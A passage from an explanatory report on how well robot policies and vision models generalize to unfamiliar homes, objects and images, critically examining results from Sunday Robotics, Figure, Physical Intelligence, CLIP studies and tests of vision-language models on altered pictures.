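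They tried this recipe on towel folding. Four people collected the data for this task and for unplugging a charger in one afternoon. In eight new places, with new towels, the robot succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, or 87.5%. However, the task was far easier than the folding done in a laundry. Each towel lay on the table already folded several times and at most 15 degrees askew, and the robot only had to grasp the left edge and fold it over to the right. A fold could count as a success with an overlap only a little more than a third of the maximum. All five failures occurred in three of the eight places. Five trials per place are too few to tell whether those places were harder or the failures clustered there by chance. But a robot's owner needs it to work in one particular room, and the average over eight places is weak evidence of how well it will work there.

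Others have since collected far more data in this way. *RDT2*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations recorded with a hand-held device.

### Help from data about other things

Lin and colleagues' policies did not have to learn to interpret images solely from recordings made in thirty-two places, which seems a small number given how much houses differ. The policies processed camera images with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on the demonstrations. When they instead trained a network of the same design from scratch on the same pouring data, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Using DINOv2 without fine-tuning gave a score of zero. The robot needed both the broad visual training and the demonstrations, and a count of places measures only the demonstrations.

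Most developers now rely on some version of this combination. According to Epoch AI, companies with quite different designs are betting that broad pretraining produces better robots than training from scratch on each task. Physical Intelligence tested this idea on household chores with π0.5, a policy it released in April 2025 for wheeled robots with two arms. The policy first generates a short step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movements to carry it out.

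In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues used about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from robot arms fixed in place in many other homes, robots in laboratories, and images and text on the web. Black and colleagues think robot recordings alone cannot feasibly cover every plausible situation in a long task such as cleaning a kitchen.

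To measure the effect of variety, the researchers fine-tuned versions of the policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct samples for each version, so versions with more locations had fewer samples from each. They then tested the robot in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the data, where it had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. Average performance generally improved as the number of locations grew. The 104-location version did about as well as a version trained directly on recordings from the test rooms.

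Data from a hundred other places had therefore become roughly as useful as data from the test rooms themselves. That match disappeared when Black and colleagues trained only on wheeled-robot data, and both the version trained on 104 locations and the version trained in the test rooms did much worse. The robot presumably learned skills from the other sources that it needed in any room and that the 400 hours of wheeled-robot data covered too thinly.

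Some of these sources mattered more than others. In a separate test, a person named an object on a kitchen counter, and the robot had to pick it up and put it away. According to Physical Intelligence, the full policy went for the correct object 86% of the time when the type of object was familiar from training. The figure was 74% without the laboratory data and 66% without the data from fixed arms in other homes. Leaving out the web data made a difference only for types of object absent from the robot data, which makes sense, since a robot can learn what a funnel looks like from a captioned photograph even if no robot has ever handled one.

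The match with the control shows that the two policies performed about equally, but not how well. The scoring gives partial credit, so a robot that moves half the dishes gets about 50%. Black and colleagues also ran three of the chores in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and found performance similar to that in the mock rooms. Three homes are a small sample for a claim about homes in general, and the companies that followed used more homes.

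### A gap that in-house tests cannot reveal

Sunday Robotics, whose claim of 99.1% success appears in the previous section, measured the generalization gap directly. Its wheeled robot, Memo, runs on the ACT-2 model. Sunday first trains the model on data from people doing chores in sensor-equipped gloves, then fine-tunes it on robots at its own premises. According to News Anyway, the gloves cost about $200 to make and copy the shape and sensor layout of the robot's hands.

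Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) compares versions that had the same fine-tuning but different amounts of pretraining, each tested at folding clothes. Without pretraining, the robot succeeded in 96% of trials in settings represented in the fine-tuning data and in 14% of trials with unfamiliar settings and garments. Testing that version only in Sunday's office would have made it look nearly finished. With about an eighth of the pretraining data, the figures were 100% and 90%. With all of it, both were 100%.

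Each figure comes from 50 trials. As with the Berkeley robot's 50 folds, a perfect record is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, so a gap of several percentage points could go undetected. But the early rise from 7 successes in 50 to 45 in 50 is far too large to be chance.

How quickly the remaining errors disappear is much less clear, because Sunday published another table of success rates at different amounts of pretraining, and the figures differ. That table also compares selecting high-quality recordings with sampling uniformly as ways to choose a subset of the data.

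| Share of pretraining data | Unfamiliar settings, gap experiment | Other table, high-quality subset | Other table, uniform subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | – | – |
| About 12% | 90% | 75.6% | 43.8% |
| 25% | 92% | 87.9% | 53.6% |
| 50% | 96% | 92.3% | 64.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Sunday does not explain the disagreement. The versions may have had different fine-tuning, or the tests may have included different garments. The uniform column also does not follow a power law. The first two doublings of the data each removed about a fifth of the errors, but the last one cut them fortyfold, from 35.9% to 0.9%. The model with all the data was the flagship that Sunday planned to put into homes, and it may have received extra refinement that the smaller versions did not, in which case the last row reflects more than additional pretraining.

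One comparison within the other table is easier to trust because both versions belong to the same experiment. Training on an eighth of the recordings, chosen for quality, gave 75.6% success, while training on half of them, sampled uniformly, gave 64.1%.

Sunday also argues that strong pretraining makes later corrections carry over to new situations. It fine-tuned four copies of the pretrained model on one demonstration each, using a different folding technique for each copy. All four then used their new technique on a garment that wasn't in the fine-tuning data. If this holds generally, an engineer could correct a failure in the office and expect the correction to work in a stranger's bedroom. The four successful copies make that plausible, but they don't establish how often a correction would carry over.

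### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested pretraining on a humanoid robot that has to walk around the room as well as use its hands. In September 2026 it announced Helix 2.5, the network that controls the robot. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot do chores there with no new training. He also posted four hours of video, which at normal speed is too short to show all the attempts Figure counted.

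Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the test's rules. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold towels, or make a bed. It had at most one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and the four corners of each towel had to end up within an inch of one another. It used the beds, sofas and folding surfaces already in the house. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiment began. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the task data, and people reviewed its work. A task counted as a success only if the robot completed all of it without a safety intervention.

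The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to the Kommersant columnist Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A policy without the pretraining completed 9%, or 8.3% in Леви's account. Figure kept the design, task data and training settings the same and used blind evaluation, so the difference is good evidence that the pretraining helped.

The pretraining data came from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing chores and other work. Figure pays members of the public to film themselves through a phone app. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments per thousand hours of video. The company discards video that closely resembles what it already has and rebalances the rest across tasks. By the time of that announcement, the app was processing 30 minutes of video every second, or more than 40,000 hours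 a day.

Still, the control was a weak baseline. Infobae reports that the comparison policy started from random values and that Helix 2.5 learned entirely from Index, whereas its predecessor, Helix 02, had started from a vision-language model. Lin and colleagues had already found that a policy with no visual pretraining learns almost nothing that works in a new place. The rise from 9% to 56% therefore shows the benefit of Index over no pretraining, not over the web images and text that most other developers start from. Measuring that would require a third policy built on an ordinary vision-language model.

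The comparison also has only two points, all of Index or none, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of hours from that of their variety, and it gives no basis for predicting what another doubling would achieve. The 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is not a measure of the generalization gap either, because that would also require a figure from familiar rooms. Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the house, since a humanoid that has to bend over a bed and pull a duvet smooth within a minute could fail fairly often anywhere.

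Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* calls the completion rate too low for everyday chores and adds that Figure itself does not regard general humanoid robotics as solved. The change is still large for Figure, because Helix 02 had depended on data from the places where the robot would later work. A household that buys one of the new robots would not first have to let someone record its kitchen.

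### Garments, loads and whole rooms

Most of the apparent difference between Figure's 56% and Sunday's 99.1% arises because Figure counts whole tasks and Sunday counts garments. If a robot gets each toy into the basket 96% of the time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of clearing a room with 14 toys is 0.96^14, or about 56%. On the same assumption, Sunday's robot, with 99.1% success per garment, would get through a load of 15 without a failure about 87% of the time. Sunday's result is still considerably better, though on a narrower job.

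The 99.1% figure comes from 778 successes in 785 attempts in unfamiliar homes. If the seven failures were independent, the true failure rate could be from about 0.4% to 1.8%. An attempt counted as a success if the robot folded and stacked the garment without help, however many retries it needed. Half the successful folds took more than 2 minutes 13 seconds. Two annotators checked each attempt and graded the finished folds separately for neatness. Nearly three quarters of the folds had none of the listed flaws, such as edges more than two inches out of line.

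The nine types of garment ranged from shorts to blouses, and T-shirts made up 312 of the 785 attempts. No towels counted toward the 99.1%, although Sunday shows Memo folding a large one in a demonstration video and News Anyway lists large towels among the items tested. The test also excluded socks and underwear, because people usually pair or sort them. The robot folded only 19 blouses and failed on one, which Sunday tentatively attributes to light fabric that offers few stable cues for gripping and alignment.

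Sunday breaks the results down by garment, starting position and bed sheet colour, but not by home. The average would be the same whether the seven failures were occasional errors spread over many homes or all happened in one home, which would mean there was a room the robot could not handle.

Sunday proposes a reporting standard called a "Solve" to make claims like this easier to compare. A company that claims a Solve has to state how well the robot performs, including its speed and quality of work, and the range of homes, objects and starting positions over which that performance holds (the scope). It also has to state the adaptation cost, which covers any new data, fine-tuning, human intervention or modification that each new site requires. For clothes folding, Sunday declares an adaptation cost of zero per home. It used no data from the test homes or their garments to fine-tune the model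 or choose among versions.

The standard would clear up much of the confusion in this field. Gobano's 99.5% on white towels and Sunday's 99.1% on strangers' clothes are nearly equal, but stating the scope makes it obvious that they are different achievements. However, the definition sets no minimum success rate or scope, so a company can still limit the scope to whatever its robot does well. It also lets companies grade their own robots. Sunday followed good practice by fixing its scope and grading rules before the test, but it did the grading itself. Figure's results also come from the company, and Gulf News points out that they have had no independent peer review.

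### Several weeks with families

Sunday's beta programme is closer to ordinary use, since the robot stays in the house after the engineers have chosen the model. When applications opened, Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that the company planned to lend robots to fifty households in late 2026. Sunday published its first results, from 20 homes, in December 2026. The Chinese journalist 周加琦 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that families from the waiting list had used Memo for several weeks, and that the robot had carried out 121 folding jobs totalling 1,860 garments. The robot needed no extra training for any of the homes.

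Sunday's main figure from this trial is that the robot worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time. This measures how much help the robot needed and cannot be compared with the 99.1% success rate, because a robot can work unaided and still fold shirts badly. The number of interventions would be more useful, and we can estimate it. At the average speed from the July test, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is less than nine minutes. 周加琦 gives the average intervention as just under three minutes, so there may have been only three or four in the whole trial.

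If that estimate is about right, one remote operator could look after a great many homes, which would settle the cost question about Weave's Isaac 0. The estimate depends on the robot having worked as fast as it did in July, and families who volunteer for a trial may have tidier bedrooms or more patience than most. The 20 families used the robot for 121 jobs, about six each on average, so rare items have had little time to appear. A garment that turns up once a year in a household, such as a wedding dress or a wetsuit, would probably not have been among the 1,860.

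### Changes that a new house does not bring

Sunday and Figure changed the house and its contents but not the robot. In use, the robot changes too, as when someone knocks a camera or the rubber on a fingertip wears smooth. Training in many different homes does not automatically protect against this. Xing and colleagues' robot, for example, mostly failed after they swapped the cameras. Lin and colleagues noticed a similar sensitivity while collecting data. The policy worked only from certain starting positions, however many rooms the training data covered, unless the person holding the gripper began each demonstration from a different height and angle.

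Developers can prepare a policy for some of these changes with little extra work by altering the images they already have. They can darken a recording, shift its colours or generate the view from another camera position, as Xing and colleagues did, and keep the recorded movement as the correct output. By training on the altered copies, the policy can learn to make the same movement when the image looks different.

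A mechanical fault poses the opposite problem. If a worn fingertip has to squeeze a towel harder to keep hold of it, the correct movement has changed but the camera image before the grasp has not. In the terms used at the start of the report, this is a concept shift, whereas altered images address covariate shift. Adding more darkened or recoloured copies of the training images won't teach the policy to grip harder, because every copy is still paired with the original grip.

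The fault shows up afterwards, when the towel slides out of the gripper onto the floor. A policy trained to recover from mistakes will pick the towel up and try again, probably with the same weak grip. To do better, it needs an input that reveals the fault, such as a force sensor or a record of its own recent commands and their results. It also needs training examples in which the fingertip was worn. Recordings from more homes would supply such examples only if some of the robots in them were already wearing out. Sunday reports no hardware faults in its 20 homes, so its results don't test this kind of failure.

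## Recognising single objects in photographs

Researchers can isolate the effect of training data far better with photographs than with robots. They can train the same network separately on each of several image collections and run every version on the same tests, at a fraction of the cost of sending a robot to thirty homes. The task is to name the main object in a picture, which excludes harder problems such as counting objects or judging how they relate to one another. Most of the decisive experiments date from 2019 to 2024.

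### Household objects at odd angles

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph ordinary things in unusual ways in their own homes. A phone app picked the room, the viewpoint and one of 50 rotations at random, so a chair might end up on its back in a bathroom. Such pictures are scarce on photo-sharing sites, where people post what they want others to see. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, and 113 of those kinds also appear in ImageNet.

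Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own test pictures, across the 113 kinds of object the two sets share. Newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap stayed about as wide. In a preliminary trial, seven people named the objects in ObjectNet pictures correctly about 95% of the time.

Because the app recorded how each picture was taken, Barbu and colleagues could trace much of the loss to particular changes. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between viewpoints and 20 between rotations. When tested only on pictures with the more favourable settings, the networks recovered most of their usual accuracy.

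Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, a network from 2016, on ObjectNet pictures. Its accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images of each kind of object, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. The 10-point gain from 8 images was small compared with eleven other datasets, where the same number had typically added about 37 points. However, the earlier layers stayed the same, so the network still had to rely on visual features it had learned from ImageNet. Retraining all of it might have helped more.

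Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, attributed part of the original drop to the number of objects in each picture as well. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show several. He drew a box around the right object in each of 18,574 pictures and ran networks on only the boxed area. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, and for bananas it went from 27% to 70%. His own scores on the full pictures were lower than the published ones, so he estimates that cropping recovers only 10 to 15 points of the published loss. Even a 30-point gain would leave a gap of at least 15 points. He also found some wrong labels and some objects that people can hardly recognise, and no amount of training data would fix these problems.

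### Effective robustness

In Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better*, Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, took the ObjectNet result as a sign that researchers had been overfitting to ImageNet, or teaching to the test. If overfitting fully explained the result, better scores on ImageNet would have stopped leading to better scores on other datasets.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 networks on ImageNet and on many altered or newly collected sets of pictures. Among the 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the new photographs very closely. All 78 did worse on the new photographs, but the networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were generally more accurate on the new photographs too.

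This creates a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a training method makes a network less brittle, because a higher score on the shifted test may only reflect a better network overall. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β through the ordinary networks and defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the acc₂ expected of an ordinary network with the same acc₁.

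ImageNetV2 is a set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's test set. People do equally well on both sets, but *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2. An ordinary network that gets 75% on ImageNet should therefore get about 63% on ImageNetV2. If a new network with the same ImageNet score gets 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is the difference between its actual and expected scores, or 6 points. A larger ordinary network might get 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNetV2 score is nearly as high as the new network's, but if 68% is the expected score for a network with 80% on ImageNet, its effective robustness is zero.

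High effective robustness doesn't by itself make a network useful. On one test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than comparable networks without that training, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

Of the techniques that Taori and colleagues examined, only training on larger and more diverse data improved robustness to several kinds of new photographs, and the gains were small and inconsistent. At best, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images from an internal Google collection, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other was slightly below zero. Average accuracy on blurred, noisy and similarly corrupted pictures correlated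 only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so Lohn's experiment on damaged photographs is limited evidence about how systems handle new scenes.

Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. The smaller sets produced less accurate networks, but their effective robustness was the same. This resembles the white-towel case, because a random half of ImageNet contains the same mix of situations as the whole. Taori and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would probably take new algorithmic ideas, since even a thousand times more data had not come close to closing it.

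### What made CLIP different

A much larger improvement came within a year. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when a picture and a caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. It needs no labelled ImageNet examples for this.

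OpenAI's CLIP paper compares the model with ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet network. Both get 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP gets 72.3% and ResNet-101 gets 32.6%. Because their ImageNet scores are equal, nearly all of the 40-point difference counts as effective robustness. This advantage shrinks when developers fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, although *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that a significant part remains. Fine-tuning presumably teaches the network regularities that hold in ImageNet but not in other photographs.

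CLIP differed from earlier networks in too many ways for this comparison to show which difference had helped. Fang and colleagues listed five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the matching method.

To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site where many ImageNet pictures came from. They trained one network on these pictures with the text, in the same way as CLIP, and a second on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The two networks showed roughly the same relation between accuracy on standard and shifted test sets, and neither approached CLIP's robustness.

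Fang and colleagues then removed nearly all the language from training on YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. Training CLIP on this set produces effective robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, by having it match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on about 1.7 million of the pictures, which they labelled by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

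The remaining candidates did no better. Varying the test captions in more than a hundred ways changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Networks that learned from ImageNet by similar matching methods gained little or nothing. To assess the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments with fractions of a dataset, including those of Taori and colleagues, who had warned that size might begin to matter only in collections larger than ImageNet.

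These experiments are strong evidence that the pictures mattered most, but the networks in them had low accuracy. The one trained on ImageNet pictures with Flickr text scored 31.5% on ImageNet, less than half of CLIP's score, so applying the result to CLIP means assuming that the same cause operates at much higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

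Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to a "more diverse" training distribution. Their experiments show that replacing ImageNet with YFCC-15M changes robustness, but the two collections differ in many ways besides diversity. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) further complicates the explanation. It compares CLIP networks trained on six sources of captioned images, and no source was best on every shifted test. Combining sources did not reliably help, and tended to dilute the robustness that the best single source gave. A developer therefore can't count on adding images from another website to make a network more robust.

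### How much of the test was already on the web

The tests may not have been out-of-distribution for CLIP, since its 400 million training images came from the web and could include many similar pictures. OpenAI did not release those images, so researchers examined this possibility with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to a test picture than the nearest ImageNet training picture was. A CLIP network trained on the rest had no closer matches to the tests than an ordinary ImageNet network has. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test pictures cannot be the main explanation for CLIP's generalization.

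In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles from the training data. They separated LAION's photographs from its drawings, paintings and other renditions, trained CLIP on one style and tested it on the other. This time, CLIP lost much of its performance on the unseen style, so much of its apparent ability to handle new styles had come from seeing those styles in training. The two results are compatible, because deleting the nearest matches to a sketch of a dog still leaves plenty of other sketches from which a network can learn how lines on paper correspond to animals. A network trained only on photographs has no such examples to learn from.

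In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues estimated how often about 4,000 concepts from standard tests appear in the images and captions of five training collections, then compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, so every tenfold increase in examples of a concept added about the same number of percentage points. As a hypothetical example, if 100 pictures of a concept gave 30% accuracy and 1,000 gave 40%, reaching 60% would take 100,000.

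This correlation persisted when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for similarity between training and test pictures, and when they used synthetic data. That suggests it does not arise only because rare concepts are harder to recognise, as they can be when, for instance, two obscure bird species look nearly identical. The models also did poorly on a test the researchers assembled from concepts that are rare in the training collections. ObjectNet contains unusual views of very common objects, so CLIP's success on it is little evidence of how well the model recognises things that hardly anyone photographs.

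### Rotated objects and new combinations

Photographs of upside-down buses are rare even on the web. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) generated pictures of objects in unusual poses by rotating 17 detailed three-dimensional models around each of three axes and placing them on different backgrounds. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, and tested 38 networks on more than 27,000 pictures. Accuracy averaged 29.5 percentage points lower for unusual poses than for upright ones, and the drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

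The largest version of Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. Networks with very large training sets generally did best, but the ranking did not depend on training set size alone. A smaller version of Noisy Student, trained on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on far less data. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat the best Noisy Student either. Abbas and Deny suggest that this is partly because Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of pictures. CLIP did worse than expected for a network trained on 400 million images, possibly because it had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's categories.

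The best network still mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield. Some errors may be unavoidable, since a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. Abbas and Deny did not test people on the same pictures. They also ran the networks on frames from videos of real objects. The average drop was only 5.2 points on these frames, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well as on ordinary views. However, the videos contain fewer extreme poses, because the people filming walked around the objects but mostly left them upright.

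The drop in accuracy grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 percentage points when Abbas and Deny rotated the objects around all three axes and also changed their size. For most networks, accuracy on the combined changes was close to the product of the accuracies on each change alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 90% on resized ones would be right about 72% of the time on objects that are both rotated and resized. If accuracy falls in the same way with further changes, a network that does well on each of ten changes alone could still fail on most pictures that combine them.

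Developers cannot collect images of every combination of features, so it matters whether a network can learn the features separately and combine them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained networks on controlled sets of images and tested them on combinations left out of training. They varied the number of images separately from the number of features and the share of possible combinations in the training set. Adding more images of the same combinations was not enough, but greater variety helped, as it did for Lin and colleagues' robot in new places.

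Uselis and colleagues trace the improvement to how the network represents a picture. With enough combinations in its training data, a network tends to represent a red square as the sum of one set of numbers for red and another for square. It can then work out an unseen combination from familiar ones:

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle.

With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine all 100. CLIP and DINO (a network trained on images without captions) did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have this structure only in part. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that data diversity matters separately from dataset size and network design.

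### Altered pictures after web-scale training

Older tests that use damaged pictures reveal much less about networks trained on billions of web images. The web is full of blurred and badly compressed photographs, so these are no longer out-of-distribution. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six kinds of distortion that should be rare even on the web, including mosaics and arrangements of stickers and geometric shapes. The distortions were hard for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini. But Li and colleagues also tested people under laboratory conditions, and the best models matched or beat the best people, whereas earlier networks had generally done worse than people at such tasks. A large drop in a model's accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person would have done better.

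Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much the size of the training set contributes. They took 36 models, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and altered pictures with noise, coloured masks, pasted objects and changes of artistic style. Their measure is the share of pictures that a model classified correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. Averaged over the kinds of alteration, the failure rate in per cent follows

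failure rate ≈ 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

By this formula, ten times as many images lowers the failure rate by about 3 points. Over the whole range, a roughly 18,000-fold increase, the rate falls from about 36% to 23%. This may overstate the effect of data, because the models with more data also tended to be larger, and the formula does not separate the two. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13.4 points. However, among CLIP models of the same design, those with more training data were almost always more robust, so data seems to have an effect of its own.

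The choice of images could matter more than their number. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close, but their developers used about 155 times as many images.

People did clearly better than the models on one of these alterations, a mask of coloured shapes laid over the picture. Six volunteers sorted the masked pictures into ten categories and averaged more than 93% accuracy even with the strongest mask. Several models' accuracy fell sharply with the faintest. Zimmerli and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50, an older ImageNet network, on a training set in which half the pictures were masked. Afterwards it handled masks with new shapes, but not masks with new colours.

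## Understanding whole scenes

A network can label a photograph "mug" from a few telling features, but understanding a whole scene also requires working out how the objects are arranged. A person looking at a kitchen counter can count the mugs, see that the knife lies to the left of the plate, and infer that the half-visible kettle continues behind the cereal box. After walking around the counter, they still know which mug is which.

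Arrangements of objects fall outside the training distribution much more easily than the objects themselves. If each of ten familiar objects can stand in any of twenty places, there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible arrangements. Nearly every cluttered room is therefore new to the model, even when everything in it is ordinary. A model that has not learned something general about counting and space has to guess from what such rooms usually contain.

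### How a model reads a picture

Researchers mostly test vision-language models on such questions. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design with three parts. The vision encoder divides the image into small squares and produces a list of numbers for each one. Cambrian-S uses SigLIP 2 as its encoder, which, like CLIP, learned by matching pictures with captions. A small network called the connector then converts each list into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model takes in the converted lists, followed by the question, and writes an answer.

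Detail can get lost at every stage. Software often shrinks a picture before the encoder processes it. If a photograph 3,000 pixels wide shrinks to 384, a bird's leg 10 pixels wide ends up just over one pixel wide. The encoder may also drop details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact curve of a line. With video, the model usually receives only a sample of the frames. Yang and colleagues used 128 evenly spaced frames in their main video tests, which would be one every 28 seconds for an hour-long video. Even if the necessary detail reaches the language model, the model may not use it.

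Developers often train the three parts separately. For Cambrian-S, the researchers started with an existing text model, trained only the connector at first, and then fine-tuned the model on questions about images and later about videos. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) instead describes continuing the pretraining of an existing language model on about 15 trillion tokens (small pieces of input) of mixed text and imagery. Its developers claim that this improves language and vision together, whereas adapting a finished language model to pictures weakens one or the other.

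### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use what is in a picture when it contradicts what they have learned. They had an image generator draw well-known animals and add a leg to each, then kept the 91 best results: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also altered the logos of car and shoe brands, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Other pictures showed flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column.

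Another set contained optical illusions, half in their original form and half altered so that the well-known answer was wrong. In one famous illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and in the altered version they really are unequal. A further set contained grids that the researchers invented, in which a single cell broke the pattern. With three sizes of each picture, the test had 1,392 images. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

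In a preliminary check, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about familiar, unaltered pictures correctly. The check left out the invented grids, which had no familiar original. On the main test, the models averaged 17%. They were right 2% of the time on animals and game boards, 6% on logos, 9% on flags, 22% on grids, 26% on chess pieces and 51% on illusions. The illusion score covers both original and altered versions, and it is no better than guessing because those questions had only two possible answers. On the altered illusions alone, the models were right 24% of the time. Without the illusion set, the average on the main test falls to about 11%.

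Of the models' answers, 76% would have been right for the ordinary version of the subject, which suggests that poor counting alone doesn't explain their low accuracy. When Vo and colleagues asked whether a five-legged puma was an animal with four legs, and put similar yes-or-no questions about the other subjects, the models were right only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered counting accuracy by another 2 to 6 points.

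The background mattered even more. When Vo and colleagues removed it, average accuracy rose to 38% and the share of expected answers fell to 35%. The size of the image file made little difference, so shrinking the images was probably not the main cause. But the models did much worse on car logos than on shoe logos, perhaps because a logo takes up less of a picture of a car.

Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, and it counted legs with 95% accuracy. Unless the classifier was detecting traces of the image editing, the encoders had preserved the extra leg and the error arose later, in the language model. Memory does not seem to explain every error, since no model could have memorised the invented grids, and more than half of the wrong answers there followed the pattern in the surrounding cells. The models seem to favour answers that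 either their training or the rest of the picture makes likely.

Relying on expectation is often sensible. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model's visual evidence distinguishes four legs from five correctly 95% of the time. Evidence of that quality favours the answer it points to by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. When it points to five legs, the odds that the dog really has five are

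(1 / 9,999) × 19 ≈ 1 / 526.

Four is still by far the better guess for how many legs a dog has. More pictures of ordinary dogs would not correct this expectation, because they would not make five-legged dogs seem more likely. A person can overcome the same expectation by looking again until the evidence is overwhelming.

This calculation makes the models look more reasonable than they were. After several examples of five-legged pumas, a sensible guesser would expect to see more. Vo and colleagues gave the models such examples, and it didn't help. Some models replied with doubts about whether the examples were valid. People also made mistakes on the test, with accuracy ranging from about 45% to 96% under a time limit.

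### Half a million questions about rooms

Developers can also add examples of the skill itself, since ordinary pictures may be the wrong data for this problem. Yang and colleagues tried this with VSI-590K, a dataset of 590,667 spatial questions and answers about 5,963 videos and 44,858 still images, mostly of indoor spaces. Five of its ten sources are real recordings in which the objects' positions were measured, so a program could fill in question templates and calculate the answers. A typical question is which of two objects is closer to a third. More examples came from simulated scenes and from frames of YouTube room tours and robot recordings. Other models estimated the objects' positions in those frames.

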